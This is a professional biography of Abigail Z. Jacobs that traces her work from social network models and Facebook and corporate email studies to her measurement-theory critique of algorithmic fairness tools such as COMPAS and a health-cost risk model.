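# Abigail Z. Jacobs: a professional biography, from network science to measurement in AI

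## Education and career, from Northwestern to Michigan

Abigail Z. Jacobs is a computational social scientist, which means she studies social life with large data sets and statistical models. She is an assistant professor of information and of complex systems at the University of Michigan. Jacobs trained as a computer scientist and wrote her doctoral thesis on social networks. She later became known, largely through joint work with Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, for applying the social sciences' theory of measurement to questions about algorithms, such as how to measure an algorithm's fairness and how to tell whether that measurement is any good.

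An office can illustrate the vocabulary of both halves of that career. A *network* is a set of nodes and the edges that join them. In the office, each employee is a node, and an edge joins any two who email each other. Suppose a manager wants to know how close the friendships among the staff are. Closeness of friendship is a *construct*, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly. The manager can count evening emails instead, and that count is a *proxy*, an observable quantity that stands in for the construct. A rule such as "score each pair by its evening emails in a month" is an *operationalization*, the specific procedure or model that turns the construct into numbers. A more careful manager might build a statistical model in which every pair of employees has an unseen degree of closeness that makes emails more or less likely, and estimate that closeness from the emails. The unseen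 closeness is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model that can't be observed and must be inferred from data. Either manager may be wrong, because two people who email each other in the evening may just share a deadline.

### Northwestern and Santa Fe

Jacobs earned a BA at Northwestern University in mathematics and the Mathematical Methods in the Social Sciences program, according to *About*, a page on her website (Jacobs, 2017). She recalled discovering complex systems through her dormitory around the end of her first year in *Abigail Jacobs*, a student profile for the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research center in New Mexico. She joined the group of Uri Wilensky, which makes NetLogo, a program for agent-based modeling, in which researchers give simulated individuals simple rules and observe how they behave together. The game theory and econometrics in her degree interested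 her but "didn't seem like enough", which she attributed to a lack of computation.

Jacobs spent the summer of 2010, before her final year, at the institute as a research student under Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist who works on networks. A census records where people live, so population density maps based on it show where people are at night, but not where they are when working or travelling. Jacobs proposed to estimate density more finely in both space and time. She planned to test how well mobile phone data could do this for Nairobi. For the United States, she listed other possible indicators, including the locations of cash machines and Starbucks branches, posts on the social network Gowalla, and internet addresses. She argued that better estimates could help with urban planning, emergency preparation and studying how disease spreads.

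In the same profile, Jacobs said that she got excited about networks and also about "finding problems with the way we use and measure with them". Her interest in measurement thus predates her writing on algorithmic fairness by years, although a student's web page is limited evidence and the abstract describes only a plan. The earliest paper on her publication list, a 2011 preprint with Cosma Shalizi, Kristina Klinkner and Clauset, dates from just after that summer. She was its undergraduate co-author.

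### Boulder and Microsoft Research New York

Jacobs did her doctorate at the University of Colorado Boulder, where Aaron Clauset had joined the computer science department in 2010. His curriculum vitae lists her among his doctoral students, with a PhD in computer science in 2017 and a dissertation titled *Comparative, population-level analysis of social networks in organizations*. In it, she compared many networks of the same kind, whereas earlier scholars had mostly examined one at a time. A Graduate Research Fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported her during the degree.

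With Clauset, Daniel Larremore and others, she also ran a workshop on statistical inference for network models alongside NetSci, the main network science conference, in Berkeley in 2014, Zaragoza in 2015 and Seoul in 2016. In 2015 she helped organize the Women in Machine Learning Workshop, which is held alongside the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. She served on the board of directors of the Women in Machine Learning organization from 2018 to 2019.

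From 2015 to 2017, while still a doctoral student, Jacobs was an intern and then a consulting researcher at Microsoft Research in New York. Her network research connected her to the company at that stage. In *Informal Social Networks in Firms*, a talk she gave at Microsoft Research under her Boulder affiliation, she compared communication networks inside many companies. The talk's page also lists Duncan Watts, then a principal researcher there, with whom she published the study in *Management Science* in 2021.

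### Berkeley

Jacobs then became a postdoctoral fellow at the Haas School of Business at the University of California, Berkeley. She was there by June 2018 and stayed until she moved to Michigan in the fall of 2019. She also continued her research on networks. In *Assembly in Populations of Social Networks* (2018), a short paper that lists her Berkeley address, she urged researchers to study whole populations of online communities and firms the way ecologists study groups of islands.

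At Berkeley, Jacobs also joined the Algorithmic Fairness and Opacity Working Group (AFOG), a group of faculty, postdocs and graduate students based at the School of Information. Jenna Burrell and Deirdre Mulligan directed it, and a research gift from Google's Trust and Safety division funded it. The group met every two weeks during the 2017–2018 academic year and held a summer workshop on June 15, 2018, described in *Report from the first AFOG Summer Workshop* (Burrell, Mulligan and Kluttz, 2018). Jacobs sat on the opening panel, about what a technical "fix" for fairness can and cannot accomplish, with Moritz Hardt of Berkeley's computer science department, Lena Gunn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Andy Schou of Google.

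The panel's conclusions read like an early version of the question she later studied. The panelists rejected the idea that a single mathematical definition could settle what fairness is. They complained that people who build machine learning systems focus on error rates and on comparing performance on training and test data, and seldom ask whether a variable captures the concept behind it. They thought social scientists were generally better at this. The written account of the panel gives two examples of questionable assumptions: that an IQ score is an unbiased measure of intelligence, and that arrests and convictions accurately measure criminal activity. In the terms of the office example, both assumptions treat a proxy as the construct.

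Burrell and colleagues report the discussion as the view of the panel and rarely distinguish between speakers, so it is impossible to say how much of this came from Jacobs. Mulligan has since written with Jacobs on the governance of AI and on the US Census Bureau's adoption of a privacy method.

### Michigan

Jacobs joined the University of Michigan's School of Information and its complex systems program in fall 2019, according to the university's announcement, *UMSI welcomes new faculty in fall 2019* (Sendra, 2019). The announcement listed her interests as structure, governance and inequality in sociotechnical systems, where technology and social arrangements are hard to separate, with measurement and social networks as the two strands. It also mentioned the social structure of the opioid epidemic, which her own summary of her interests no longer includes. As of December 2026, the School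 of Information's *Abigail Jacobs* page still lists her as an assistant professor in both units.

Faculty at the University of Michigan School of Information study how people use information and technology. They come from fields as different as computer science, law and public health, and the school awards degrees from the bachelor's to the doctorate, including one in health informatics and one in applied data science. Jacobs taught the school's analytics projects course from 2020 to 2023. Since 2025 she has taught a two-part capstone in information analysis, a course built around a substantial project for students near the end of their degree.

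The other half of her appointment is in complex systems, a field that looks for structure shared by very different systems. In both an ecosystem and an economy, for example, the parts react to one another and adapt, so a method that works on one may also work on the other. The University of Michigan's *Center for the Study of Complex Systems* lists more than 50 participating faculty from nearly every college of the university. In an advertisement for a post on EconJobMarket, the center listed topics from artificial life and cognition to health disparities and offered a joint appointment with another department, like the one Jacobs has. She taught the center's Foundations of Complex Systems from 2019 to 2022 and has taught its History and Philosophy of Complex Systems since 2023.

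Jacobs lists three doctoral students on her website, all in the School of Information: Amina Abdu; Meera Desai, co-advised with Dallas Card; and Nneka Udeagbala, co-advised with Silvia Lindtner. Abdu and Desai are also her frequent co-authors. Her postdoctoral researcher is Anna Clemencia Guerrero. At Michigan, Jacobs is also affiliated with the Michigan Institute for Data Science and the Center for Ethics, Society, and Computing (ESC), where she is a faculty member.

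### The connections with Microsoft

Jacobs's career includes several connections to Microsoft, which short biographies can easily confuse. She held her Microsoft post in New York from 2015 to 2017, during her doctoral years, as part of her work on networks. Her postdoctoral post was at Berkeley, not Microsoft.

Jacobs also has ties to Microsoft Research through co-authorship rather than employment. Several of her regular collaborators, especially Wallach, belong to FATE, its group on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics in AI. In 2020 Jacobs, Su Lin Blodgett, Solon Barocas, Hal Daumé III and Wallach gave a tutorial on the meaning and measurement of bias at FAccT, the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness. The following year Jacobs and Wallach published "Measurement and Fairness" there, which set out the measurement argument in full.

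The third connection is a fellowship in Microsoft Research's AI and Society program, which pairs outside scholars with the company's researchers for a year. The School of Information announced Jacobs's selection in February 2024, and she renewed the fellowship in 2025. Microsoft Research's *AI & Society Fellows* page lists her and Angelina Wang of Cornell Tech on a project to measure the harms that AI systems cause, with Wallach as principal investigator and eight more Microsoft staff. In its call for applicants, Microsoft Research asked the team to find ways to determine whether existing measurement approaches are valid and reliable, and to develop new approaches. It also wanted joint research papers and a public white paper, with advice on when organizations should not use the recommended approaches.

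In *UMSI assistant professor Abigail Jacobs earns Microsoft Research AI and Society Fellowship* (Hindi, 2024), Jacobs said that plenty of people talk about the harms of AI, "but they're not talking about how we measure those harms." She added that arguments about algorithms are usually technical, which shuts out the people the decisions affect.

The fellowship seems to have achieved its purpose. A 2025 position paper on evaluating generative AI as a problem of social science measurement has twenty authors, including both fellows, Wallach, all but one of the other Microsoft researchers assigned to the project, and Jacobs's student Desai. This collaboration gives an academic critic of measurement a hearing inside a company that builds and sells AI systems, but it also means that much of her best-known work on the subject has co-authors employed by that company. Those ties alone are not a reason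 to doubt the work's arguments.

### Workshops and grants

In 2023, Jacobs began taking the measurement question to people who write standards and advise governments. She first worked with the Center for Advancing Safety of Machine Intelligence (CASMI) at Northwestern, her old university. CASMI's *Workshop to Explore Safety Measurement in Artificial Intelligence* explains that participants at a center meeting that January kept returning to the difficulty of measuring what machine learning models do, and that the center asked her to help coordinate a workshop on the problem. The workshop took place on July 18 and 19, with 32 participants from universities, industry and government.

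CASMI's report on the event, *Measuring Safety in Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Jacobs calling AI safety "fundamentally a measurement problem" and describes her public conversation with Wallach about the social and political assumptions in AI systems. The most telling example came from Mona Sloane, a sociologist who shared a 2022–2023 grant with Jacobs to study motion capture technology. Sloane described an audit of two tools that rate job applicants' personalities. Both tools rated the same person differently depending on whether they read a resume or a LinkedIn profile. A conventional audit that only compared results across demographic groups could miss this inconsistency.

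A second workshop, held in Washington on October 16 and 17, dealt with the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of guidelines whose "measure" function covers risk assessment. Organizations have to work out much of the practice for themselves, and the workshop's organizers wanted a testbed, a controlled setting for assessing both how AI systems perform and how they affect society. Northwestern McCormick's *Workshop to Explore Sociotechnical Standards to Better Manage AI Risks* (2023) lists Jacobs as a leader of the event, along with CASMI, the Federation of American Scientists and TRAILS, a research institute supported by NIST and the NSF.

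In 2024 she joined a planning committee at the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the US government. The committee planned a workshop series on human and organizational factors in managing AI risk. According to the published proceedings, *Evaluation, Testing, and Oversight* (2025), she opened the June 20 session with Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist and co-chair of the committee. A second session, on paths forward, met in Washington on July 2.

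Her grants since 2025 have focused more on governance. She is principal investigator of "Interrogating Conflicting Accountabilities", an NSF project that runs from 2025 to 2027 as part of a program on accountable software, with Simone Zhang of New York University as co-investigator. In 2025, a University of Michigan initiative on democracy and civic empowerment gave her a grant to study how algorithmic governance comes to seem legitimate in government agencies and industry standards. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic research funder, selected her the same year for a grant from its Humanities and AI Virtual Institute.

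## Research on social networks, 2011 to 2021

Jacobs's first paper, the 2011 preprint, was about forecasting when the process behind the data keeps changing. Her doctoral papers were about networks. In most of them, she and her co-authors had many records of what people did, such as the games they played or the messages they sent, but wanted to know something the records didn't show.

In *Detecting Friendship Within Dynamic Online Interaction Networks*, Merritt, Jacobs and colleagues (2013) used players' own reports of friendship to test how well interaction records identify friends. The records covered 700 million games of *Halo: Reach*, an online shooting game, played by 17 million people over 305 days. In an anonymous survey, players picked out their friends from a list of everyone they had ever played with, and 847 of these respondents appeared in the records. The team tested nine statistics,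 fitting each on half of the survey data and checking it on the other half. The best one measured how regularly two people played together. Given a random pair of friends and a random pair of non-friends, it ranked the friends higher 99% of the time. The number of times one player helped the other score did almost as well, at 98%. The team also reported that regularity of play classified 95% of pairs correctly, but only 0.2% of the pairs were friends, so answering "not friends" every time would be right 99.8% of the time. The survey was limited because respondents were unusually skilled and played roughly ten times as much as the average player, and because the team counted everyone they left unmarked as a non-friend. To extend the method to all 17 million players, the team had to choose a cutoff for friendship, and two reasonable cutoffs gave networks of 31 million and 11 million friendships.

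### Hidden groups and weighted edges

Jacobs's main methodological work at Boulder was on inferring hidden groups in networks. It built on the *stochastic block model*, in which each node has a latent group label, and the labels of two nodes determine the probability of an edge between them.

Suppose an office has four employees. Ana and Ben email each other, Carla and Dev email each other, and no other pair does. Two people in the same group have a 0.8 probability of emailing, and two people in different groups have a 0.1 probability. If the groups are Ana with Ben and Carla with Dev, the probability of this pattern is 0.8 × 0.8 for the two pairs who email, multiplied by 0.9 four times for the four pairs who don't, or about 0.42. If the groups are Ana with Carla and Ben with Dev, both pairs who email are in different groups, and neither pair within a group emails. The probability is then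 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.0003. The first grouping makes this pattern about 1,300 times more probable, so it is a much better guess. In practice, a researcher would have to estimate the 0.8 and the 0.1 along with the groups.

For a network of any size, the same calculation is

$$P=\prod_{\text{edge}}p_{g_i g_j}\times\prod_{\text{no edge}}\left(1-p_{g_i g_j}\right)$$

where $g_i$ is the group of node $i$ and $p_{g_i g_j}$ is the edge probability for the groups of nodes $i$ and $j$. The first product runs over the pairs of nodes that have an edge, and the second over the pairs that don't. The groups need not be cliques. With a high probability between groups and a low one within them, for example, the model describes a network in which people mostly deal with outsiders.

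This model treats one email and a thousand emails alike. Researchers with weighted data, where each edge has a number attached, have usually kept only the edges above a chosen threshold and discarded the weights. *Learning Latent Block Structure in Weighted Networks* (Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset, 2014), published in the *Journal of Complex Networks* in 2015, shows how this can lose information. Its example is a small artificial network of four equal-sized groups, of which no threshold can recover more than three. The groups are numbered 1 to 4, and the weight of each edge is the smaller of its two endpoints' group numbers, plus a little noise. With a threshold of 2.5, only edges within and between groups 3 and 4 remain, so those two groups look identical, as do groups 1 and 2, which have no edges left. A threshold of 2 separates out group 2, because noise puts some edges above the threshold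 and some below, but it still merges groups 3 and 4.

Their solution, the weighted stochastic block model, gives each pair of groups a distribution of edge weights as well as an edge probability. In an office, emails within the sales team might average 40 a month and emails between sales and engineering five. The model combines the two kinds of evidence in one likelihood, $L$. Apart from constants that don't affect the choice of groups, its logarithm is

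$$\log L=\alpha\log P+(1-\alpha)\sum_{\text{edge}}\log f_{g_i g_j}(w_{ij})$$

Here $P$ is the ordinary block model's probability from the formula above, computed over every observed pair of nodes. The sum adds the log probability of each weight $w_{ij}$ over only the pairs that have an edge. $f_{g_i g_j}$ is the distribution of weights for that pair of groups, which the researcher can choose from a large class that includes the normal and the Poisson. $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the presence or absence of edges counts relative to their weights. At 1 the formula reduces to the ordinary block model, and at 0 it uses only the weights. Aicher and colleagues usually set $\alpha$ to one half and left learning the best value for later work.

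A zero in the data can mean that two people have no edge, that they have an edge of weight zero, or that nobody checked. Aicher and colleagues assumed that the researcher can tell these cases apart, and they dropped the unchecked pairs from the calculation. Many real data sets record all three cases as 0.

Choosing the grouping that makes the data most probable can fail badly when edges have weights. If every edge between two small groups happens to have the same weight, the best-fitting variance is zero and the likelihood becomes infinite, so the method selects a meaningless grouping. Aicher and colleagues prevented this with Bayesian priors, which work like a few imaginary observations added to each pair of groups. They used an approximation called variational Bayes, in which each node has its own probabilities of belonging to each group. The algorithm starts from a random guess at those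 probabilities and uses them to estimate the edge probability and weight distribution for every pair of groups. It then uses those estimates to recompute the nodes' probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values barely change. Because a bad first guess can lead to a bad answer, they recommended trying several random starts and keeping the best result.

The researcher also has to decide how many groups to look for. On artificial networks with eight groups, a score that penalizes needless complexity was highest at or near eight, but it became less reliable as the weights within groups overlapped more with those between groups.

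The most instructive test on real data used the 2009 National Football League season. Each of the 32 teams is a node, and an edge joins any two that played each other, weighted by the average difference in score. With the number of groups set to four, the ordinary block model produced groups that followed the league's conferences and divisions, which determine who plays whom. The weight-only version mixed the conferences and sorted the teams roughly by strength. Teams in one of its groups beat those in two weaker groups by an average of 11 points. Both groupings reflect real features of the league, and the choice between them depends on the research question.

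Aicher and colleagues also hid 20% of the possible edges in five real networks and predicted them from the rest. They repeated this 25 times. The table gives the average squared error, where lower is better. "Balanced" means $\alpha$ = 0.5.

| Network | Edge exists? Ordinary | Edge exists? Balanced | Weight: ordinary | Weight: balanced | Weight: weight-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US airports | 0.0158 | 0.0156 | 0.0632 | 0.0543 | 0.0486 |
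| Research collaboration between countries | 0.1138 | 0.1167 | 0.0497 | 0.0462 | 0.0407 |
| Committees of the US Congress | 0.1640 | 0.1648 | 0.0634 | 0.0594 | 0.0571 |
| Student social network | 0.00535 | 0.00535 | 0.0851 | 0.0845 | 0.0726 |
| College football | 0.0346 | 0.0344 | 0.0145 | 0.0140 | 0.0124 |

The weight-only version was best at predicting weights on all five networks, but worse than the other two at predicting whether an edge exists. The balanced version was a good compromise. The abstract's claim that the weighted model did at least as well as the best alternative "in all cases" is slightly too strong, since the ordinary model was clearly better at predicting which countries collaborate. To compare the models fairly, the team used four groups for every network, so the scores don't show how well each model would do with the number of groups that suited it best. The team acknowledged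 that good prediction doesn't guarantee that the groups are meaningful.

Aicher, the first author, was an undergraduate at the time, according to Clauset's curriculum vitae. Aicher, Jacobs and Clauset had already reported in a 2013 workshop paper, *Adapting the Stochastic Block Model to Edge-Weighted Networks*, that their model outperformed thresholding. With Daniel Larremore and Clauset, Jacobs published a 2014 method for finding groups in bipartite networks, which have two types of nodes, such as people and the committees they sit on, and edges only between the types. In a 2015 preprint with Jennifer Dunne, Cristopher Moore and Clauset, she used network models to study the role of parasites in food webs, the networks of which species eat which.

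### *Assembling thefacebook*

Even a better model of one network can't show whether a pattern in it is typical. If students at one college mostly befriend people in their own major, that could be how colleges work in general or an accident of that college's history. Jacobs's comparison with islands in her 2018 paper drew on an experiment from the late 1960s, in which the ecologist E. O. Wilson and his collaborators fumigated six small islands, killing all the animals, and watched new communities form on each. Having several similar islands let them see how much the outcome varied.

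Facebook opened at Harvard on February 4, 2004, as thefacebook.com, then admitted other colleges in stages, at first with little support for contact between them. In *Assembling thefacebook*, Jacobs, Way and colleagues (2015) studied a September 2005 snapshot of the first 100 colleges. It contains 1,208,316 users and 93,969,074 friendships, all between people at the same college, and includes details such as graduation year, gender and major. Samuel Way was another of Clauset's doctoral students. The other coauthors were Johan Ugander, of Microsoft Research and Stanford, and Clauset.

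The snapshot doesn't record when users became friends, but the colleges had joined at different times, so the team could compare newer networks with older ones instead of following a single network as it grew. They used student newspapers, a company media kit and archived copies of the site's front page to work out when each college got access. To estimate what share of students had joined, they divided the number of undergraduate accounts at each college by its full-time enrollment. The estimate exceeded 100% at a few colleges because of part-time students, duplicate accounts or errors in the enrollment figures.

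A network's size explained only some of its structure, whereas it should explain the structure of a network that simply grows. The average number of friendship steps between two users rose with the logarithm of the number of users, as it does in random networks. But the average number of friends had little or no relation to the network's size or to how long the college had had access. The share of students who had joined was more informative. In networks where this share was high, students had more friends on average, friendships were spread more evenly among them, and paths between students were slightly shorter than the network's size would predict.

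Jacobs and colleagues concluded that such networks form in two phases. At first, people join faster than friendships form, and the distances between members grow. Once most of the available population has joined, new friendships mainly link existing members, and the distances shrink. In support, they cited earlier research that found the average distance across all of Facebook peaked in 2008 and then fell. Their conclusion is plausible, but their data were a single snapshot, so they can't show any one college passing from the first phase to the second.

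The most interesting results came from two *natural experiments*, in which outside circumstances happen to put similar people in different conditions. One involved the class of 2009, the freshmen of fall 2005, who generally got access to Facebook that summer with their university email addresses. Colleges start at different times. Orientation began on August 10 at Auburn and on September 26 at UCLA, so in the snapshot from early September, some freshmen had been living together for weeks, while others had met almost entirely online. Those already on campus were more likely to have joined Facebook and had more friends there. Like older students, they tended to befriend people of their own gender. Freshmen who had not yet arrived tended to befriend the opposite gender and seemed to be treating Facebook, Jacobs and her coauthors wrote, "like a dating website."

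Some of the gap could reflect the region or the kind of college rather than timing, because 11 of the 15 colleges in the paper's appendix with orientation dates of September 10 or later are in California. The dates are also uncertain. The team found 2005 calendars for 71 colleges and estimated dates for the other 29 from later calendars, and an error of a week could put a class on the wrong side of the snapshot.

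The other natural experiment involved the class of 2004. Facebook reached 34 of the colleges before these students graduated and the other 66 afterwards. More than a year later, class members from the 34 early colleges were still more likely to have joined and had more friends on the site. Other features of their networks showed no strong trend. The team inferred that time together on campus largely determined how big these networks became. The early colleges resembled the others in size, location and whether they were public or private. But the first were Harvard, Columbia, Stanford and Yale, and graduates of the early colleges had longer to sign up, so the study can't fully separate the effect of campus life from those advantages.

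### Email in 65 firms

Jacobs then applied the comparative approach to companies. Organization theorists have long been interested in a firm's informal network, meaning who actually talks to whom rather than who reports to whom. But data on individual employees at many firms had been too hard to get for large comparisons. In 2018, Jacobs pointed out that the sociologist Peter Blau had called half a century earlier for systematic comparison of many organizations.

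Jacobs and Watts studied anonymized data from a business email system in *A Large-Scale Comparative Study of Informal Social Networks in Firms* (2021). The data covered 1.8 billion messages sent by 1.4 million users at 65 publicly traded US firms in seven industrial sectors. In a 2018 summary of the work, Jacobs reported that the firms had between 2,000 and 200,000 employees and gave the number of emails as more than two billion.

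The study grew out of her doctoral research. In 2018 Jacobs cited her 2017 dissertation and a manuscript with Watts for the findings on the 65 firms, and presented those findings and the Facebook study as two examples of the same method. The manuscript was then called *When Do Networks Matter?*, and the study found that networks mattered less often in these firms than one might expect.

The firms differed widely on every network characteristic that Jacobs and Watts measured, and size accounted for some of the variation. They found no clear association between a firm's network and its age, industry or performance. But *centralization*, the degree to which communication depends on a few well-connected people, was higher in firms whose staff were more spread out geographically, and differences in network size did not explain this. A firm with many offices may need a few people to link them,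 but the data can't show whether distance produces centralization or whether centralized firms find it easier to open distant offices.

The lack of a link with performance is the most provocative result, because much of the interest in informal networks comes from the idea that they affect how well a firm does. The study includes more than a million people, but the sample for questions about whole firms is only 65. With a sample that small, a standard significance test would miss a true correlation of 0.2 about two times in three, so networks could have a modest effect on performance that the study didn't detect. The sample also contains only large public companies in one country that used the same email system, and small or new firms might look different.

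Email is also only a proxy for informal communication. Two people who share an office may rarely email each other, and anonymized records of who emailed whom don't show whether a message contained advice, gossip or a meeting invitation. If the most valuable conversations happen in person, a study could find no relation between email networks and performance even where informal networks matter a great deal.

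Jacobs described the result more cautiously over time. In her talk at Microsoft Research, she reported "no meaningful relationship" between networks and performance and suggested that earlier findings from case studies were "perhaps overstated." In the 2021 article, she and Watts reported "no clear associations" and called their results preliminary. The later wording fits a sample of 65 firms better. The case studies may still have overstated the importance of networks, but showing that would require data from more firms and records beyond email.

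## The argument of "Measurement and Fairness"

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021), first posted as a preprint in 2019, argues that many harms usually blamed on biased data or algorithms come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization. In the study of 65 firms, emails stood in for conversations, and a poor match could at worst mislead other researchers. When a school district or a court relies on a similar stand-in, someone can lose a job or stay in jail. The argument is conceptual and draws on cases that others had already published, with no new experiment. Jacobs and Wallach expected social scientists to know the material already, and even to wonder why anyone needed to write it down, but thought most computer scientists had never heard of it.

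### Measurement models and their assumptions

Jacobs and Wallach start with height, which seems to need no theory at all. Each measurement is the true value plus an error:

$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $h$ is a person's true height, $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$th measurement of it and $\epsilon_n$ is the error in that measurement. If the errors are normally distributed around zero, they tend to cancel out, so the average of many measurements approaches $h$. Someone still has to decide whether height includes shoes and hair, and for a wheelchair user, sitting height may matter more than standing height.

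The heights could instead come from dating profiles. Earlier research had found that both men and women overstate their height on dating sites, but that men do so more often and by more. These errors don't center on zero, so averaging can't remove them. If men added 3 cm on average and women 1 cm (invented numbers), a million profiles would give precise averages, but the average man would still appear 3 cm too tall and the gap between the sexes 2 cm too wide.

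Socioeconomic status is harder to measure because no instrument measures it directly. A researcher needs a *measurement model*, a statistical model that links a construct to observable data. The construct is treated as a latent variable, like the hidden groups in a block model. The simplest measurement model sets status equal to income and assumes that the income records contain no errors. Either assumption can be wrong. The UK's Universal Credit system added up a claimant's wages over a rolling one-month period. Human Rights Watch pointed out that someone paid £1,000 on March 30 and £1,000 on April 29 could therefore appear to earn £2,000 a month and receive too little benefit.

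Many US school districts use *value-added models*, which infer a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' test scores. In one widely used system, EVAAS, the core of the model is roughly

$$y = \mu + \sum_t w_t\,\tau_t$$

where $y$ is a student's score, $\mu$ is the state or district average, $\tau_t$ is the effect of teacher $t$ and $w_t$ is the share of the student's instruction that teacher $t$ provided. The sum covers past teachers as well as current ones. The formula assumes that teachers' effects simply add up, and it has no term for a student's home life. Calling the result "effectiveness" also assumes that test scores capture what good teaching is.

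### Reliability

*Construct reliability* is the degree to which a measurement model gives similar outputs for similar inputs, including at different times. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate it with an example from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*. A value-added model gave Tim Clifford, a New York City middle school teacher with 26 years of experience, a score of 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching ability is very unlikely to change that much in a year, so the model was probably measuring something else, or mostly noise.

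A district would have to compare many teachers' scores in successive years to learn how unreliable such scores are in general, because one teacher's scores can't show that. A changed measurement can also be correct, since most people get shorter as they age. Reliability is not enough by itself, because a bathroom scale can consistently read five kilos too heavy.

### The seven aspects of validity

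*Construct validity* is the degree to which measurements are meaningful and useful measures of the construct they are said to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects, drawn from political science, education and psychology. One of their main cases is COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending.

| Aspect | Question | Case |
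|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the measurements look plausible? | Using income to measure socioeconomic status ranks a chief executive above a barista, as most people would expect. |
| Content | Does the operationalization capture the whole construct and nothing else? | COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending, so it misses crimes that lead to no arrest and includes false arrests. |
| Convergent | Do the measurements agree with other, already validated measurements of the construct? | Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher, got a low value-added score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and students' parents. |
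| Discriminant | Do they correlate with other constructs only as much as the constructs are really related? | A US measure of socioeconomic status would be suspect if it had no correlation with race or a perfect one with gender. |
| Predictive | Do they predict related things that the model left out? | Measurements of height should predict weight to some extent. |
| Hypothesis | Do they support interesting hypotheses about the construct? | People with low incomes tend to have worse health, as theories of status predict, but students from wealthy families are an exception. |
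| Consequential | What happens when people use the measurements? | Value-added scores encouraged teachers to "teach to the test". |

To establish content validity, a researcher has to say which meaning of the construct they intend, choose the right variables and combine them in the right way. The EVAAS formula can be challenged both on its choice of variables and on how it combines them.

Convergent validity can be misleading. COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of any other tool that counts arrests, but that agreement would prove nothing about crime. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) also warns that several indicators may agree because they share the same institutional bias.

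Arrests are a poor proxy for crime, but Jacobs and Wallach go further and write that using them means COMPAS "can only exacerbate racist policing practices". The evidence on violent crime is more complicated. Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, analyzed violent incidents known to police in 16 states from 2007 to 2016. For assault and robbery, police generally arrested white offenders at higher rates than Black offenders, largely because arrest rates were lower in places where more of the offenders were Black. For murder and rape, the rates were similar. The data exclude unreported crimes. They also exclude drug and traffic offenses, for which Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that minorities face a higher risk of arrest. COMPAS counts new arrests for any misdemeanor or felony, so it is hard to know the net direction of its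 error.

The seven aspects overlap. Jacobs and Wallach admit that the line between predictive and hypothesis validity depends on what counts as an interesting hypothesis, and that some traditions merge the two. The overlap matters little if the aspects are used to find problems, but it would matter a lot if someone added them up into a score.

Jacobs and Wallach set no threshold at which a measurement counts as valid. They call this "a key feature, not a bug", because validity is a matter of degree, and people have to argue for it. Two careful teams could therefore examine the same tool and disagree about whether to use it. The framework does have two firm rules. Measurements that look implausible are unlikely to be valid in other ways, and nobody should use measurements in a context where the consequences of using them would compromise values worth upholding.

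Fabris, Purpura and colleagues applied the framework early on, in *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020). They built a measure of how far a search engine answers stereotypically gendered queries with similarly gendered documents, then went through the framework's seven aspects of validity one at a time. They skipped face validity as too subjective and said they couldn't properly discuss predictive validity without a user study. Readers can therefore see which evidence is missing, which they couldn't learn from a single accuracy figure.

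### Health-care costs and health-care needs

The paper's most convincing case is a model that US health systems use to choose patients for high-risk care management programs, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and more appointments. The health systems wanted to choose the patients who would benefit most, and assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. The model used future health-care costs as a proxy for those needs.

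Two hypothetical patients have the same illnesses, and each needs $10,000 of care a year. The first gets all of it. The second has no car and can't easily take time off work, so she gets only $6,000 of care. The program admits anyone with predicted costs above $8,000. Even if the model predicts both patients' costs perfectly, the program will admit the first and reject the second, so better cost predictions can't fix the problem. If the second patient always gets 60% of the care she needs, the program won't admit her until she needs more than $13,300 of care.

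Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), found this pattern in a real model, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. The program automatically identified patients for enrollment if their risk score was above the 97th percentile. At that percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year. The model did not use race as an input, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so a check of the cost predictions alone would have found almost nothing wrong. In the top 5% of predicted risk, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

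Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. When the outcome was total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. The share was 21.0% for avoidable costs, such as emergency visits, and 26.7% for active chronic conditions. Predicting conditions instead of total cost made the model worse at finding expensive patients, with its highest-risk group accounting for 12.1% of all costs rather than 16.5%. The manufacturer confirmed the original bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it tried predicting a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

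Jacobs and Wallach connect the case to several aspects of validity. Content validity fails because costs leave out needs that never led to spending. Predictive validity fails because Black and white patients with similar predicted costs were not similarly healthy, and consequential validity fails because using the model made existing health disparities worse.

Their argument about discriminant validity is weaker. They say that because of racial disparities in health, one would expect more than 18% of the patients the model selected to be Black. But only about 12% of the patients in the study were Black, so Black patients were already overrepresented among those selected. The 18% is low only relative to how sick the patients were. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally sick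 at the margin, and the Black share rose to 46.5%.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a doctor has to diagnose a condition before it counts, and the sickest patients may not benefit most from the program. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings, which depend less on a doctor's judgment, also showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score.

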